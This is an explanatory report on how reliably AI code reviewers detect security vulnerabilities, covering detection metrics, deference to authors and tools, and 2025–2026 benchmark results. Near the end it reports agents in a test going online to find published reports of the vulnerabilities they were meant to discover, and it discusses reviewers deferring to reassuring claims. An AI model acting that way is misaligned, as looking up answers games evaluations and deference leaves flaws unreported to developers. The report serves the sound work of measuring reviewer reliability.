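# How reliably AI code review detects security vulnerabilities, and whether deference causes misses

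## AI code review and how its misses are counted

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it joins the shared code. The author submits the change as a pull request, which consists of a title, a description and a diff, the list of lines added and removed. Reviewers comment, the author revises, and someone with the authority to merge the result does so. An AI code reviewer is a language model, or a product built on one, that reads and comments on pull requests. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

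Some of the faults in those changes are vulnerabilities, which an attacker could use to break the system's security. A miss, or false negative, occurs when the reviewer does not report a vulnerability in the code under review. Misses are hard to study because they leave no trace. The author can see and dispute a wrong comment, but the absence of a comment looks the same whether the reviewer missed a vulnerability or there was none to find.

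### Two vulnerabilities

SQL is the language in which programs query databases. Here a program builds a query by gluing a visitor's input into the middle of a command:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE owner = '" + name + "'"
```

If the visitor types `alice`, the database returns Alice's accounts. If the visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the first quotation mark ends the name early and the rest becomes part of the command. The condition is then true for every row, so the database returns everyone's accounts. This attack is called SQL injection, and the usual fix is to send the name separately from the command, so that the database never reads the name as part of it.

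An out-of-bounds write is a different sort of fault, common in C and C++, where the programmer manages memory by hand:

```
char buf[16];
for (int i = 0; i <= 16; i++) buf[i] = input[i];
```

The first line reserves 16 slots, numbered 0 to 15. The loop writes 17 times, so the last write goes past them into memory used for something else. An attacker who controls the value written there may be able to crash the program or, in worse cases, take it over. The correct version differs by one character, with `<` in place of `<=`.

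Security researchers label such faults in two ways. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues kinds of fault, such as SQL injection (CWE-89) and out-of-bounds writes (CWE-787). Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) assigns a number to a specific vulnerability in a specific product. For example, CVE-2014-0160 is Heartbleed, a fault in the OpenSSL encryption library.

### What goes in and what comes out

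GitHub, the code-hosting company, sells an AI code reviewer under its Copilot brand. GitHub's *Application card* for the product describes how it works. The software combines the code changes with other context, such as the pull request's title and body, adds any custom instructions from the repository's maintainers, and sends it all to a language model as a prompt. The model's reply appears as comments on particular lines, sometimes with a suggested edit.

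The prompt often also includes commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to each saved step of their work. Copilot can also draw on issue trackers, internal documentation and incident records. Some systems add the output of a static analyser, a program that examines code for faults without running it. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) describes designs in which the analyser lists candidate defects and the model classifies each one as real or not.

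The person whose work is under review writes much of this, including the title, the description, the commit messages and the comments in the code. Copilot also reads its custom instructions from the branch that holds the proposed change, so a pull request can alter the instructions for its own review. GitHub explains in its user guide that reading them from that branch lets a team try out new instructions before merging them.

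In the simplest setup, an AI reviewer receives one prompt, gives one answer, and cannot look anything up. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested models this way on 534 files in which human reviewers had pointed out a security defect, taken from four open-source projects. The model received one file at a time, because the whole set of changed files would not fit into the prompt; the median file alone had 815 lines. For each defect, the model had to return a line number, a type, a description and a fix. If it found none, it had to return a fixed sentence saying so. Some versions of the prompt added the commit message or a list of CWE types. For each of the two strongest models, the best prompt included one of these extras, so material from outside the code can help a reviewer as well as mislead it.

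If a diff shows only the line that builds the query in the SQL example, a one-pass reviewer that receives nothing else cannot tell whether an attacker can exploit it. That depends on where `name` comes from, and the code that reads the visitor's input may be in a file that the change does not touch. An agentic reviewer can call tools to search the repository and open other files, using the results to choose what to look at next. Copilot's reviewer became generally available in this form in March 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026). Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when they gave it access to the repository and the ability to run code. This is a company's evaluation of its own product and concerns bugs in general, but the result is consistent with the SQL example.

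Products differ in how they review code. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service in which several agents examine a change in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. The service then checks the candidate problems against how the code behaves, removes duplicates, ranks the rest by severity and posts them. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. Copilot has "Lite" and "Balanced" effort levels, and it falls back to a more limited review when the service that runs its agentic features is unavailable. It also skips some files, including dependency lists such as `package.json`. A detection rate measured on "Copilot" or "Claude" therefore describes one configuration at one date, and may not carry over to the review a given team receives.

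### Counting hits and misses

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 code changes, 20 contain a vulnerability. A reviewer flags 12 of those 20 and misses the other 8. It also flags 98 of the 980 changes that have no vulnerability.

The detection rate, also known as recall, is the share of vulnerable samples that the reviewer flags, which here is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of samples without the vulnerability that it flags, which is 98 out of 980, or 10%. Precision is the share of its flags that are right. The developers receive 110 flags, of which 12 are right, so precision is about 11%.

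Suppose 2% of code changes are vulnerable, and an AI reviewer catches 60% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of safe changes. About eight in nine of its flags would be wrong, because vulnerable changes are so rare. On a test set in which half the samples are vulnerable, the same detection and false alarm rates would give a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of about 86%. Many test sets have this composition because researchers like to use pairs of samples that show the same code before and after a security fix. Pairs are a good way to test whether a reviewer can recognise the flaw, since a reviewer that flags everything detects every vulnerability but gets no pair right. However, precision on such a set is a poor guide to precision in daily use. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, since it would be 89% for the reviewer in the first example and 98% for one that never flagged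 anything.

Vendors often count comments instead of whole changes. *We ran 20 experiments to improve AI code review recall*, by Kodus, which sells an AI code review tool, reports a baseline configuration that found 72 of 136 known bugs and produced 170 false positives. The most thorough configuration found 84 and produced 328. The detection rate rose from 53% to 62%, while precision fell from about 30% to about 20%. Nobody can calculate a false positive rate from such figures, because the number of places in the code that could have received a false comment is unknown.

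An AI reviewer can flag vulnerable code for the wrong reason. It might flag code with an out-of-bounds write but blame a harmless variable three lines further up. A yes-or-no test counts this as a success, but a developer who follows the comment will leave the vulnerability in place. Correct identification is a stricter standard that requires the reviewer to name the actual vulnerability. If 4 of the 12 catches in the example had named the wrong fault, the detection rate would still be 60%, but the rate of correct identification would be 40%. The difference matters for any experiment that tries to make a model more suspicious. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), a study of how cues outside the code affect eight models, found that models often changed a verdict from "safe" to "vulnerable" without being able to identify the actual vulnerability.

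Even the stricter standard, which requires a review to identify the specific bug, can overstate a reviewer's accuracy, because a reviewer that lists thirty possible faults will name the right one fairly often. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) had human raters judge whether a model's critique included a bug the researchers had specified beforehand, and notes that long critiques covering many points tend to score higher. Rates of correct identification should therefore be reported with a false-alarm figure.

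The answer key can also omit defects, because the files that Yu and colleagues used contain those that human reviewers had noticed. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their test on known bugs. If the model reports something that no human had spotted, the key cannot show whether the report is a false alarm or a real defect. A defect that both the humans and the model missed is not counted, so a detection rate measured on known bugs may overstate the share of all defects that the model finds.

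### Ability to discriminate and willingness to flag

Two reviewers may have the same detection rate even though one is good at telling vulnerable code from safe code and the other simply flags a great deal. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates a reviewer's ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code from its tendency to flag code.

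The theory assumes that each piece of code produces some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Vulnerable code produces more on average, but the two distributions overlap. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds its reporting threshold, the strength that a suspicion must have before the reviewer reports it. Write H for the detection rate and F for the false positive rate. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

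The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the center of the bell curve, in standard deviations. A proportion of 50% gives 0, larger proportions give positive numbers and smaller ones give negative numbers. The quantity d' (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the reviewer's average suspicion of vulnerable code and its average suspicion of safe code. If d' is zero, the reviewer is guessing. The quantity c is the position of the threshold for flagging code relative to the midpoint between those two averages. The reviewer flags code less readily when c is positive and more readily when c is negative.

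In the worked example, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d' is 1.53 and c is 0.51. This reviewer can partly distinguish vulnerable code from safe code, but it leans toward not flagging. The table shows two ways it could catch more of the 20 vulnerabilities.

| Reviewer | Detection rate | False positive rate | Caught of 20 | False alarms | Precision | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
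| As in the example | 60% | 10% | 12 | 98 | 11% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Same ability, lower threshold | 78% | 22% | about 16 | 217 | 7% | 1.53 | 0 |
| Greater ability, same false positive rate | 78% | 10% | about 16 | 98 | 14% | 2.05 | 0.26 |

Lowering the threshold catches about four more vulnerabilities but adds about 119 false alarms. Only the reviewer in the last row has become better at recognising vulnerable code. If a paper gives only the detection rate, readers cannot tell the second row from the third.

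The same arithmetic applies when something makes a reviewer flag less code. Suppose a reassuring pull request description cuts the detection rate from 60% to 40%. If the false positive rate also drops, from 10% to about 4%, d' is unchanged and the description has only made the reviewer more reluctant to flag anything. If the false positive rate stays at 10%, d' falls to about 1.03, which means the reviewer has become worse at distinguishing vulnerable code from safe code. Distinguishing between these two cases requires an experiment with safe samples as well as vulnerable ones.

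The formulas assume that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, which need not be true of a language model. They also fail at rates of 0% or 100%, where z has no finite value. Some models come close to these limits in practice. Liu and Gao point out that some flag nearly every function, so they can't be pushed much further towards flagging. A small shift in such a model's verdicts may reflect how little room its flagging rate has to increase, rather than resistance to influence.

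### Three causes of a miss

An AI reviewer can miss a flaw for three reasons. The first is that it did not detect the flaw, either because the relevant file was outside its view or because it had all the code but failed to work out, for example, that a loop runs one step too far. The second is deference, where the reviewer would have reported the flaw based on the code alone but did not because somebody stated that the code was fine. The third is the reporting threshold, where the reviewer suspected a flaw but its instructions, a severity filter or a later verification step kept it from being reported.

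All of these leave the flaw unmentioned in the review, so telling them apart takes an experiment or a look inside the pipeline. The cleanest test for deference is to remove the statement and leave the code unchanged. If the review then reports the flaw, the statement was suppressing it. A more careful version replaces the statement with a true one of the same kind, so that the presence of extra text can't explain the difference. Liu and Gao do this by comparing false static-analysis notes with true ones about the same operations. The test also has to be run many times, or on many samples, because models give varying answers to the same prompt and may report the flaw in a single rerun by chance.

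For the threshold, the natural test is to ask for more. OpenAI can steer its reviewer with instructions that range from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible, and Anthropic's local review command has an effort setting that at its low end reports only the findings the model is most confident in. If the flaw appears under the permissive setting, the strict setting may have been holding it back. Changing the effort can also change how hard the model looks, though, which muddies the inference. Records from inside the pipeline are better evidence. When the flaw is on the list of candidates that the first agent drew up and absent from the comments that the developer received, a later stage removed it. (How strictly vendors set these thresholds is a matter for the studies of tools in use.)

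If the reviewer still misses a flaw when nobody has vouched for the code and its instructions are to report everything, that suggests it did not see the flaw. Two further tests can help explain why. If the reviewer finds the flaw after being given a missing file, it lacked information. If it finds the flaw when asked what happens at the faulty line, it had the information but did not use it.

If a model's written reasoning mentions a flaw that its review does not report, that is some evidence of why the flaw was missed. It is not enough on its own, because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what determined its answer.

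A preliminary study by Liu and Gao shows how the causes of misses can combine. They first had the model deepseek-chat predict the output of short Python programs and checked 1,257 factual claims in its reasoning. None of the 337 claims about the programs' fixed structure was wrong. They then had it audit 30 vulnerable and patched pairs of C and C++ functions. Working from the code alone, it judged 10 pairs correctly. When it also received a static analyser's notes as a checklist, it judged only 5 or 6 correctly, because it declared more functions safe after going through the list. In several cases it abandoned its own correct judgement in favour of a note. Liu and Gao take this to mean that models see the structure of code well enough but err in weighing others' claims about it.

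The second half of that claim is well supported, within the limits of a 30-pair sample. The first half is less secure, because short Python programs are an easy test of whether a model can detect vulnerabilities. The model had also failed on 20 of the 30 pairs before it received any notes, so deference to the analyser can't explain those failures. Some of them will have been false alarms on the patched version rather than misses.

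### Deference and sycophancy

Deference here means giving more weight to a person's or tool's claims about the code, or to their standing, than the code supports. Some trust is reasonable. Suppose the description of the SQL change includes a claim that another module has already checked `name`. A one-pass reviewer that cannot open the other module has to treat the claim as some evidence. An agentic reviewer can open the module, so it has deferred if it accepts the claim without looking and the check does not exist. Deference can also cause false alarms, as when a reviewer adopts a static analyser's mistaken warning, but only deference to claims of safety causes misses.

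Sycophancy is narrower than deference: it is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated view even when this makes its answer less accurate. If a developer writes "I'm confident this is secure, please confirm" and the model goes along with it, the model is being both sycophantic and deferential. But a reviewer that drops a correct finding because a static analyser reported a bounds check is deferring to a tool, with no stated user view to agree with. This is closer to what researchers call automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on automated aids by following them when they are wrong and overlooking what they fail to flag. Liu and Gao note that a model reading a tool's output is in the same position as the human user in studies of automation bias.

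The remedy depends on why AI reviewers miss vulnerabilities. If training has taught them to agree with users, then different training, or a prompt that hides the developer's opinion, should help. If they accept any confident statement in their input, whoever made it, hiding the developer's opinion still leaves the analyser's notes, code comments and earlier verdicts in place. An experiment that changes only what the developer says about the code can show that a reviewer defers to the developer, but it can't by itself show that training to agree is the reason.

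## Tests on code with known vulnerabilities

The simplest way to measure misses is to give a reviewer code with known vulnerabilities and count how many it reports. Scores on these tests range from zero for GitHub Copilot in early 2025 to about 75% for the best models in late 2026. The models improved a great deal in that time, but the tests also differ in what counts as a success. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 74% on one test from autumn 2026 and 42% on another.

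### GitHub Copilot in early 2025

Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, tested Copilot's reviewer while it was in public preview as of February 2025. They set up GitHub repositories where Copilot automatically reviewed every pull request, then submitted vulnerable code as pull requests. They gave Copilot no special instructions, so it worked as it would for a team that had just switched it on.

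The code came from seven sources. Three were programs deliberately filled with vulnerabilities for teaching or practice. One was a test suite built on Wireshark, a network analyser written in C. The other three were small test cases from SARD, a collection hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

| Code | Files reviewed | Comments | Subject of the comments | Some of the flaws left unreported |
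|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allsafe (mobile app) | 117 of 123 | 4 | Possible crashes and other non-security points | Hard-coded credentials, SQL injection |
| WebGoat (web app) | 1,011 of 1,019 | 1 | A typing error | SQL injection, cross-site scripting, insecure deserialization |
| Wireshark 1.8.0 | 878 of 898 | 0 | None | Memory-buffer errors, uninitialised variables |
| dvws-node (web service) | 46 of 50 | 0 | None | Command injection, access-control faults |
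| SARD cross-site scripting case | 6 of 9 | 0 | None | Cross-site scripting |
| SARD SQL injection case | 4 of 9 | 2 | Spelling | SQL injection |
| SARD cookie case | 7 of 11 | 2 | Spelling | A sensitive cookie without its "secure" flag |

In total, Copilot reviewed 2,069 files and made nine comments, none of which named a known vulnerability. When Amro and Alalfi asked for a second review of dvws-node, Copilot made seven comments, after making none in the first. Some were about password fields and sanitizing user input, but they still did not name the vulnerabilities.

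Teams don't normally submit pull requests with a thousand files, and that size might explain why Copilot reported no vulnerabilities in WebGoat and Wireshark. It can't explain the same result in the three SARD cases, which had 9 to 11 files each. Copilot skipped some of those files, which may have contained the flaws. Copilot's code review also skipped Allsafe's `AndroidManifest.xml`, the file that declares an Android app's permissions, as an unsupported language. Copilot's chat feature found vulnerabilities in the same file when asked to review it, so at least that miss came from how GitHub had set up the product.

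The study's methods section lists five datasets, which only partly match the seven in the results. Amro and Alalfi describe WebGoat as mostly C#, but also report a review of its 174 Java files. They set out to compare Copilot with CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, but give no CodeQL results. They also included no safe code, so there is no false positive rate. The evidence is enough to show that the preview reported almost no vulnerabilities, but not much more.

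Amro and Alalfi's test is also old. Their paper appeared in conference proceedings in May 2026, but GitHub had already moved the reviewer to an agentic design by then, so the test doesn't cover the current product. In July 2026, GitHub also announced separate security reviews in the Copilot app (cited in Yang, Yang and colleagues, *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, 2026). None of the tests described below covers that feature.

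### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Yu and colleagues started their experiments in December 2023, on the 534 files in which human reviewers had pointed out a security defect. They tested seven models, counting GPT-4 through ChatGPT and GPT-4 through OpenAI's programming interface separately. The others were GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, two sizes of Llama 2 and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, which they added later. One of their five prompts was a plain request, and the others added background material or told the model to reason in steps.

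DeepSeek-R1, prompted with the commit message and step-by-step instructions, did best, followed by GPT-4 in ChatGPT, prompted with the CWE list. The language models did significantly better than the static analysers that Yu and colleagues ran for comparison. GPT-4 was often vague and had trouble following the prompt's instructions, while DeepSeek-R1 more often got details of the code wrong. Errors about the code are probably worse for a developer, who may go looking for something that isn't there.

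Both models did better on shorter files and on files with security-related annotations. Race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, made up 65% of the defects in the Python files, and crashes were the largest group in the C and C++ files. A high score on this set would therefore be weak evidence that a model can detect SQL injection. Every file contained a defect, so this study has no false positive rate either. The models it tested are now several generations old.

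### Why pairs are a harder test

A reviewer can do well on vulnerable samples by flagging anything that looks dangerous, but patched code often looks just as dangerous. For example, to tell apart the two versions of the buffer loop in the first section, a reviewer has to work out how many times each loop runs.

PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ functions built by Yangruibo Ding and colleagues, is the best-known source of paired vulnerable and patched code. Its paired test set has 435 vulnerable functions, each with its patched version. *SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did little better than random guessing on this set. The best earlier result it cites is 33.8% of pairs right.

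Pinzger and colleagues took 200 of these pairs and gave each function to a two-stage reviewer with access to the surrounding repository. In the first stage, an agent lists the statements that an attacker might exploit. In the second, a fresh agent traces how data reaches each statement and confirms it, rules it out or marks it uncertain. The function counts as vulnerable if the second agent confirms at least one statement. These were the results:

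| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged | Patched functions flagged | Pairs right | Actual flaw named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (extra-high effort) | 94% | 54% | 42% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 59% | 37% | 26% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 84% | 61% | 29.5% | 57% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 42% | 23% | 23.5% | 26% |

Opus 5.5 flags nearly all of the vulnerable functions, but it also flags more than half of the patched ones, in which the known flaw is gone. Sonnet 5.5 detects 59% of the vulnerable functions and Qwen 3.8 detects 42%, but most of Sonnet's lead comes from flagging more code of both kinds. The d' values calculated from the table, which measure how well a model tells the two versions apart, are nearly the same for Sonnet and Qwen, at about 0.56 and 0.54. Opus 5.5 is much better at this than the others, with a d' of about 1.45.

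Scores of 23.5% and 26% are close to the 25% of pairs that tossing a coin for each function would get right. But coin tosses would also get 25% of pairs backwards, passing the vulnerable function and flagging the patched one, whereas these models did so for only 2.5% to 6.5% of pairs. When they failed, they usually gave both functions the same verdict.

Some of the alarms on patched functions may be right, because the functions may contain other flaws. Pinzger and colleagues also scored the results under a more lenient rule that counts such an alarm as false only if it describes the flaw the patch removed. Under that rule, and with credit for correct explanations that pointed to the wrong line, Opus 5.5 got 75.5% of pairs right. So most of its alarms on patched code were about something else, and nobody checked how many of those alarms were correct. The actual false positive rate could be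 well below 54%.

Opus 5.5 may also have had an advantage, because Pinzger and colleagues used it to draft the answer key from the published vulnerability descriptions and the fixes. They then checked every entry by hand and changed the entries for six functions, but a model may still be more likely to match a key that it drafted.

### Scores for the models of 2026

Yang and colleagues built a test that is closer to daily code review. They traced 265 vulnerabilities in nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL, to the changes that introduced them. The reviewing agent received the change, its commit message and the repository, but had no access to the web or the project's later history. It got credit only if it explained the cause of the vulnerability. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the answers, although it was also one of the models tested. A second grader, Sonnet 4.6, agreed with it on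 96.9% of the reports that contained any findings, and using Sonnet's grades instead changed Opus 5.5's result on only seven tasks.

In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored separately whether a reviewer blocked a vulnerable pull request and whether it identified the right vulnerability. They tested CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, and their own tool PRGuard, which ran on GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek v4-pro. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) gave agents the full source code of four WordPress plugins, each with one known vulnerability. The agents searched whole programs rather than reviewing changes, but the test covers web vulnerabilities, which the C and C++ tests leave out.

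| Test and date | Task | Reviewer | Detection | False positives | Correct identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinzger and colleagues, Nov 2026 | One function, with its repository; 200 pairs | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94% | 54% of patched functions | 73% |
| Yang and colleagues, Oct 2026 | Change that introduced a flaw, with its repository; 265 cases | GPT-6 sol | Not scored separately | Not measured | 76% |
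| Same | Same | Claude Opus 5.5 | Not scored separately | Not measured | 74% |
| Same | Same | GPT-5.6 sol | Not scored separately | Not measured | 56% |
| Chen and colleagues, Aug 2026 | Pull request, with its repository; 63 vulnerable, 50 repaired | GPT-5.5 in PRGuard | 68% blocked | 10% blocked | 86% |
| Same | Same kind of task; 31 vulnerable, 6 repaired | CodeRabbit | 77% blocked | 0 of 6 blocked | 52% |
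| Neef and colleagues, June 2026 | Whole plugin; 4 plugins, 60 attempts per model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not scored separately | Not measured | 63% |
| Same | Same | GPT-5.4 | Not scored separately | Not measured | 47% |

The rows come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank models across tests. Comparisons within one test are fairer. With the same software and effort setting, GPT-6 sol found 58 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 sol missed, and missed only four that the older model found. The highest score in Yang and colleagues' test was 78%, for xAI's Grok 4.6, but the differences among the top four models were not statistically significant. Twenty-three of the 265 vulnerabilities were not found by any of the eight models.

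None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and none gives a false positive rate for any GPT-6 model. Yang and colleagues ran every model on a repaired version of each change, and their results show no repaired changes flagged. But they point out that their grader must answer "no" on repaired code whatever the reviewer wrote, because it gives credit only when the vulnerability is present. The result therefore doesn't measure false positives. Opus 5.5 reported at least one problem in 85% of the repaired changes, but it is unknown how many of those problems were real.

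GPT-5.5's 86% also needs a caveat, because in 37 of its 63 cases the diff showed a protection being removed. Chen and colleagues had made those vulnerable pull requests by undoing a small part of a security fix. GPT-5.5 named the flaw in all 37, but in only 17 (65%) of the other 26. It identified more flaws than it blocked because it sometimes described the flaw correctly but did not block the change.

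In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) report false positive rates of 15% to 46% for six general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on a test of single functions. Their own company sells the security tool with the lowest rate, 9.7%, so the comparison needs an independent repeat before anyone relies on it. However, their finding that general-purpose models flag too much safe code agrees with Pinzger and colleagues' results.

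### The kind of vulnerability

In Yang and colleagues' test, the eight models found on average 73% of memory-safety flaws and 52% of logic errors. Opus 5.5 found 86% and 62%. About a third of the logic errors came from one difficult project, Chrome's JavaScript engine V8, but every model also did worse on logic errors than on memory-safety flaws in the other projects.

One likely reason is that many memory errors have a recognisable form. A reviewer can see a copy into a buffer and check whether anything limits its size. To report a missing permission check, the reviewer has to know that a check belongs there, perhaps because similar functions have one. Chen and colleagues separated the two situations in the 31 cases they gave to CodeRabbit. CodeRabbit named the flaw in 13 of the 17 cases where it was visible in the code and in 3 of the 14 where a protection was missing, although it blocked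 9 of those 14 pull requests.

Pinzger and colleagues found similar gaps, though in much smaller groups of flaws. Opus 5.5 named 84% of out-of-bounds accesses, but no model named more than one of the five resource-management flaws, such as memory that a program never releases. Access control was an exception for Opus 5.5, which named five or six of the seven flaws, depending on the effort setting. Sonnet 5.5 named one of the seven.

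In Neef and colleagues' test, all six models found the path traversal flaw, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. No model ever found the stored cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker plant a script that runs in other visitors' browsers. The test had only four plugins, so missing that flaw limited every model's score to 75%. Prompts that named the type of vulnerability generally did better than open-ended ones. A team could repeat the review once for each common type, but this would mean more runs and more comments to read.

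### The diff alone or the whole repository

One change in Yang and colleagues' set altered part of Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code. After the change, a function expected one kind of table number, but a caller outside the diff still passed it another kind. A reviewer that saw only the changed lines could warn about table numbers in general but could not find the actual mismatch.

In tests by Chen and colleagues, CodeRabbit named the vulnerability in 16 of the 24 cases where the evidence was in files that the pull request touched, and in none of the 7 where it was elsewhere. They also ran GPT-5.5 on the diff alone and then in the full version of their tool. On 19 cases, the number of vulnerabilities it named rose only from 13 to 14, but the number it could support with evidence from the code rose from 6 to 12. In 12 cases of missing protections, it blocked 1 pull request with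 the diff alone and 6 with the full tool. Besides more context, the full tool adds separate review stages and a store of knowledge about past flaws, so the gains can't be attributed to context alone.

A reviewer with access to the repository may still not look in the right place. Chen and colleagues let a Codex agent search the code freely in three cases where the decisive evidence was in a similar function with no direct link to the change. The agent blocked the pull request in four of six runs but never named the vulnerability. Yang and colleagues found that the models together detected 70% of vulnerabilities whose cause lay in one file and 39% of those that involved five or more files. More searching is not always better. In the first stage of Pinzger and colleagues' test, Opus 5.5 found far more vulnerabilities than Qwen 3.8, although it used its search tools about twice per function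 and Qwen 3.8 used them about 34 times.

### What counts as a correct answer

CodeRabbit's two scores show how much depends on the question. It blocked 77% of the vulnerable pull requests and named the vulnerability in 52%, so roughly a third of its blocks were for some other reason. (The experiments on author reputation take up correct verdicts with wrong reasons.)

Giving credit for identifying the right file is little better than asking a yes-or-no question. Yang and colleagues calculated that if any finding in a file that had held the flaw counted as a detection, the rule would have recorded a detection in about 75% of the repaired changes, where the flaw no longer existed.

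The strict rule also has a weakness, because a grader must decide whether two descriptions mean the same fault. In one curl vulnerability, a nine-line change left a request holding the address of memory that the program would later release, a fault known as a dangling pointer. All eight models reported a problem in the right file, but four described it as memory that the program never released, which is nearly the opposite fault. One of those four reports mentioned that the address pointed into memory belonging to the connection, but concluded that this was not yet a danger. Sonnet 4.6 gave that report credit and Opus 5.5 did not. Yang and colleagues agreed with Opus, though a developer who read the comment carefully might still have found the bug.

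Results also change from run to run. Neef and colleagues ran every test three times, and Opus 4.6 gave the same result all three times in 75% of cases. When Chen and colleagues ran PRGuard twice on 44 pull requests, its decision to block changed in up to a quarter of them. Yang and colleagues ran each model only once per task.

### Wrong labels and familiar code

A security advisory usually names the change that fixed a vulnerability, not the one that introduced it. Programs that trace the origin automatically are unreliable. In *VICBench*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested two leading ones on 100 vulnerabilities whose origins had been verified. The programs' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were only 33% to 40%. If a benchmark takes its labels from such a program, some of the changes it labels vulnerable are harmless, and a reviewer that correctly flags nothing is scored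 as having missed a vulnerability. To guard against this, Yang and colleagues required for most cases that the same attack fail on the code before the change, succeed after it, and fail again after the fix. People decided 48 of the 265 cases.

Even when the origin is correct, a test must also identify which line is at fault. Several earlier tests treat the lines that the fix changed as the faulty ones. Pinzger and colleagues found that in 113 of their 200 vulnerable functions, the fix left every exploitable statement unchanged, typically because the programmer had added a check before it. Those earlier tests would have marked a reviewer wrong for pointing to the dangerous statement. Pinzger and colleagues also had to replace four pairs because the "vulnerable" function contained nothing exploitable. The fault in those pairs was a missing statement whose effect appeared only in other functions.

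The models' training data may also have included information about the vulnerabilities. Two thirds of those in Pinzger and colleagues' sample date from 2021 or 2022, so their descriptions and fixes were public for years before the tested models came out. Yang and colleagues tested for an effect by comparing vulnerabilities fixed before and after each model's training cutoff. Four of the five models they could test did worse on the newer ones, by 6 to 10 percentage points, and GPT-6 sol did slightly better. None of the differences was statistically clear. They could not run the comparison for Opus 5.5 or Grok 4.6, because those models' training data extends to the end of the period the test covers. Nobody has therefore ruled out that the leading models have a moderate advantage on familiar code.

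Answers can also leak more directly. In Neef and colleagues' preliminary runs, some agents went online and found the published reports of the vulnerabilities they were supposed to discover, so the researchers told the agents not to browse. Yang and colleagues blocked network access except to the model's provider, which is safer than relying on the agent to obey.

### Real changes and the causes of misses

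Researchers choose how many vulnerable samples these tests include, so the results do not measure how often vulnerabilities occur in real pull requests. The false positive rates do not carry over to real pull requests either. Patched functions are among the hardest safe code to review, because they handle dangerous operations and were vulnerable until recently. Opus 5.5 flags 54% of such functions, but it would presumably flag far fewer changes to a button's label. Combining that 54% with a guess at how rare vulnerabilities are would therefore produce a precision figure with little meaning.

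The vulnerabilities in these tests are also a selected sample. Human reviewers had caught the defects in Yu and colleagues' set. Those in Yang and colleagues' set got past whatever review the projects had at the time, so they may well be harder to find.

Yang and colleagues' test only partly shows why the reviewer missed flaws. In 68% of the misses, the reviewer reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave a different explanation of what was wrong. In another 22%, it read the relevant file and reported nothing, which could mean that it saw no problem or that it saw one and decided not to mention it.

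Two comparisons suggest that some misses are vulnerabilities the model can find but does not report in the end. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 sol both directly and inside Codex Security, OpenAI's add-on for security scans. The add-on missed 31 vulnerabilities that the same model had found directly, and in 21 of those cases it reported nothing. In Pinzger and colleagues' test, Qwen 3.8 listed an exploitable statement in 56% of vulnerable functions in the first stage. After the second stage, which checked those statements, only 26% of the functions had a confirmed statement with a correct explanation. Part of the drop occurred because the first stage required only the right line, not an explanation. The rest occurred because the checking stage discarded correct suspicions.

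Yang and colleagues' test cannot measure whether deference causes misses, because every reviewer saw the commit message and none reviewed the same change without it. The prompt for five of the eight models also included an instruction not to infer safety from stated intent.

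## Observations of AI reviewers in real projects

Field studies of AI reviewers provide a good deal of evidence about unwanted comments but much less about missed vulnerabilities. Researchers can count the comments and see what developers did about them, but not how many vulnerabilities went unmentioned. Real pull requests, unlike benchmarks, don't come with a list of known vulnerabilities to check against.

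### What developers do with AI comments

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI and human reviewers. It covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects on GitHub, up to November 2025. AI reviewers started 56% of the conversations. Developers merged 16.6% of the specific code replacements that AI reviewers proposed, compared with 56.5% of those that people proposed.

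The gap was nearly as wide for suggestions about defects, at 16.7% for AI reviewers and 53.7% for people, so a surplus of AI remarks about style doesn't explain it. But people made only 616 such suggestions, compared with 33,019 from AI reviewers. People may have written out a fix only when they were sure of it.

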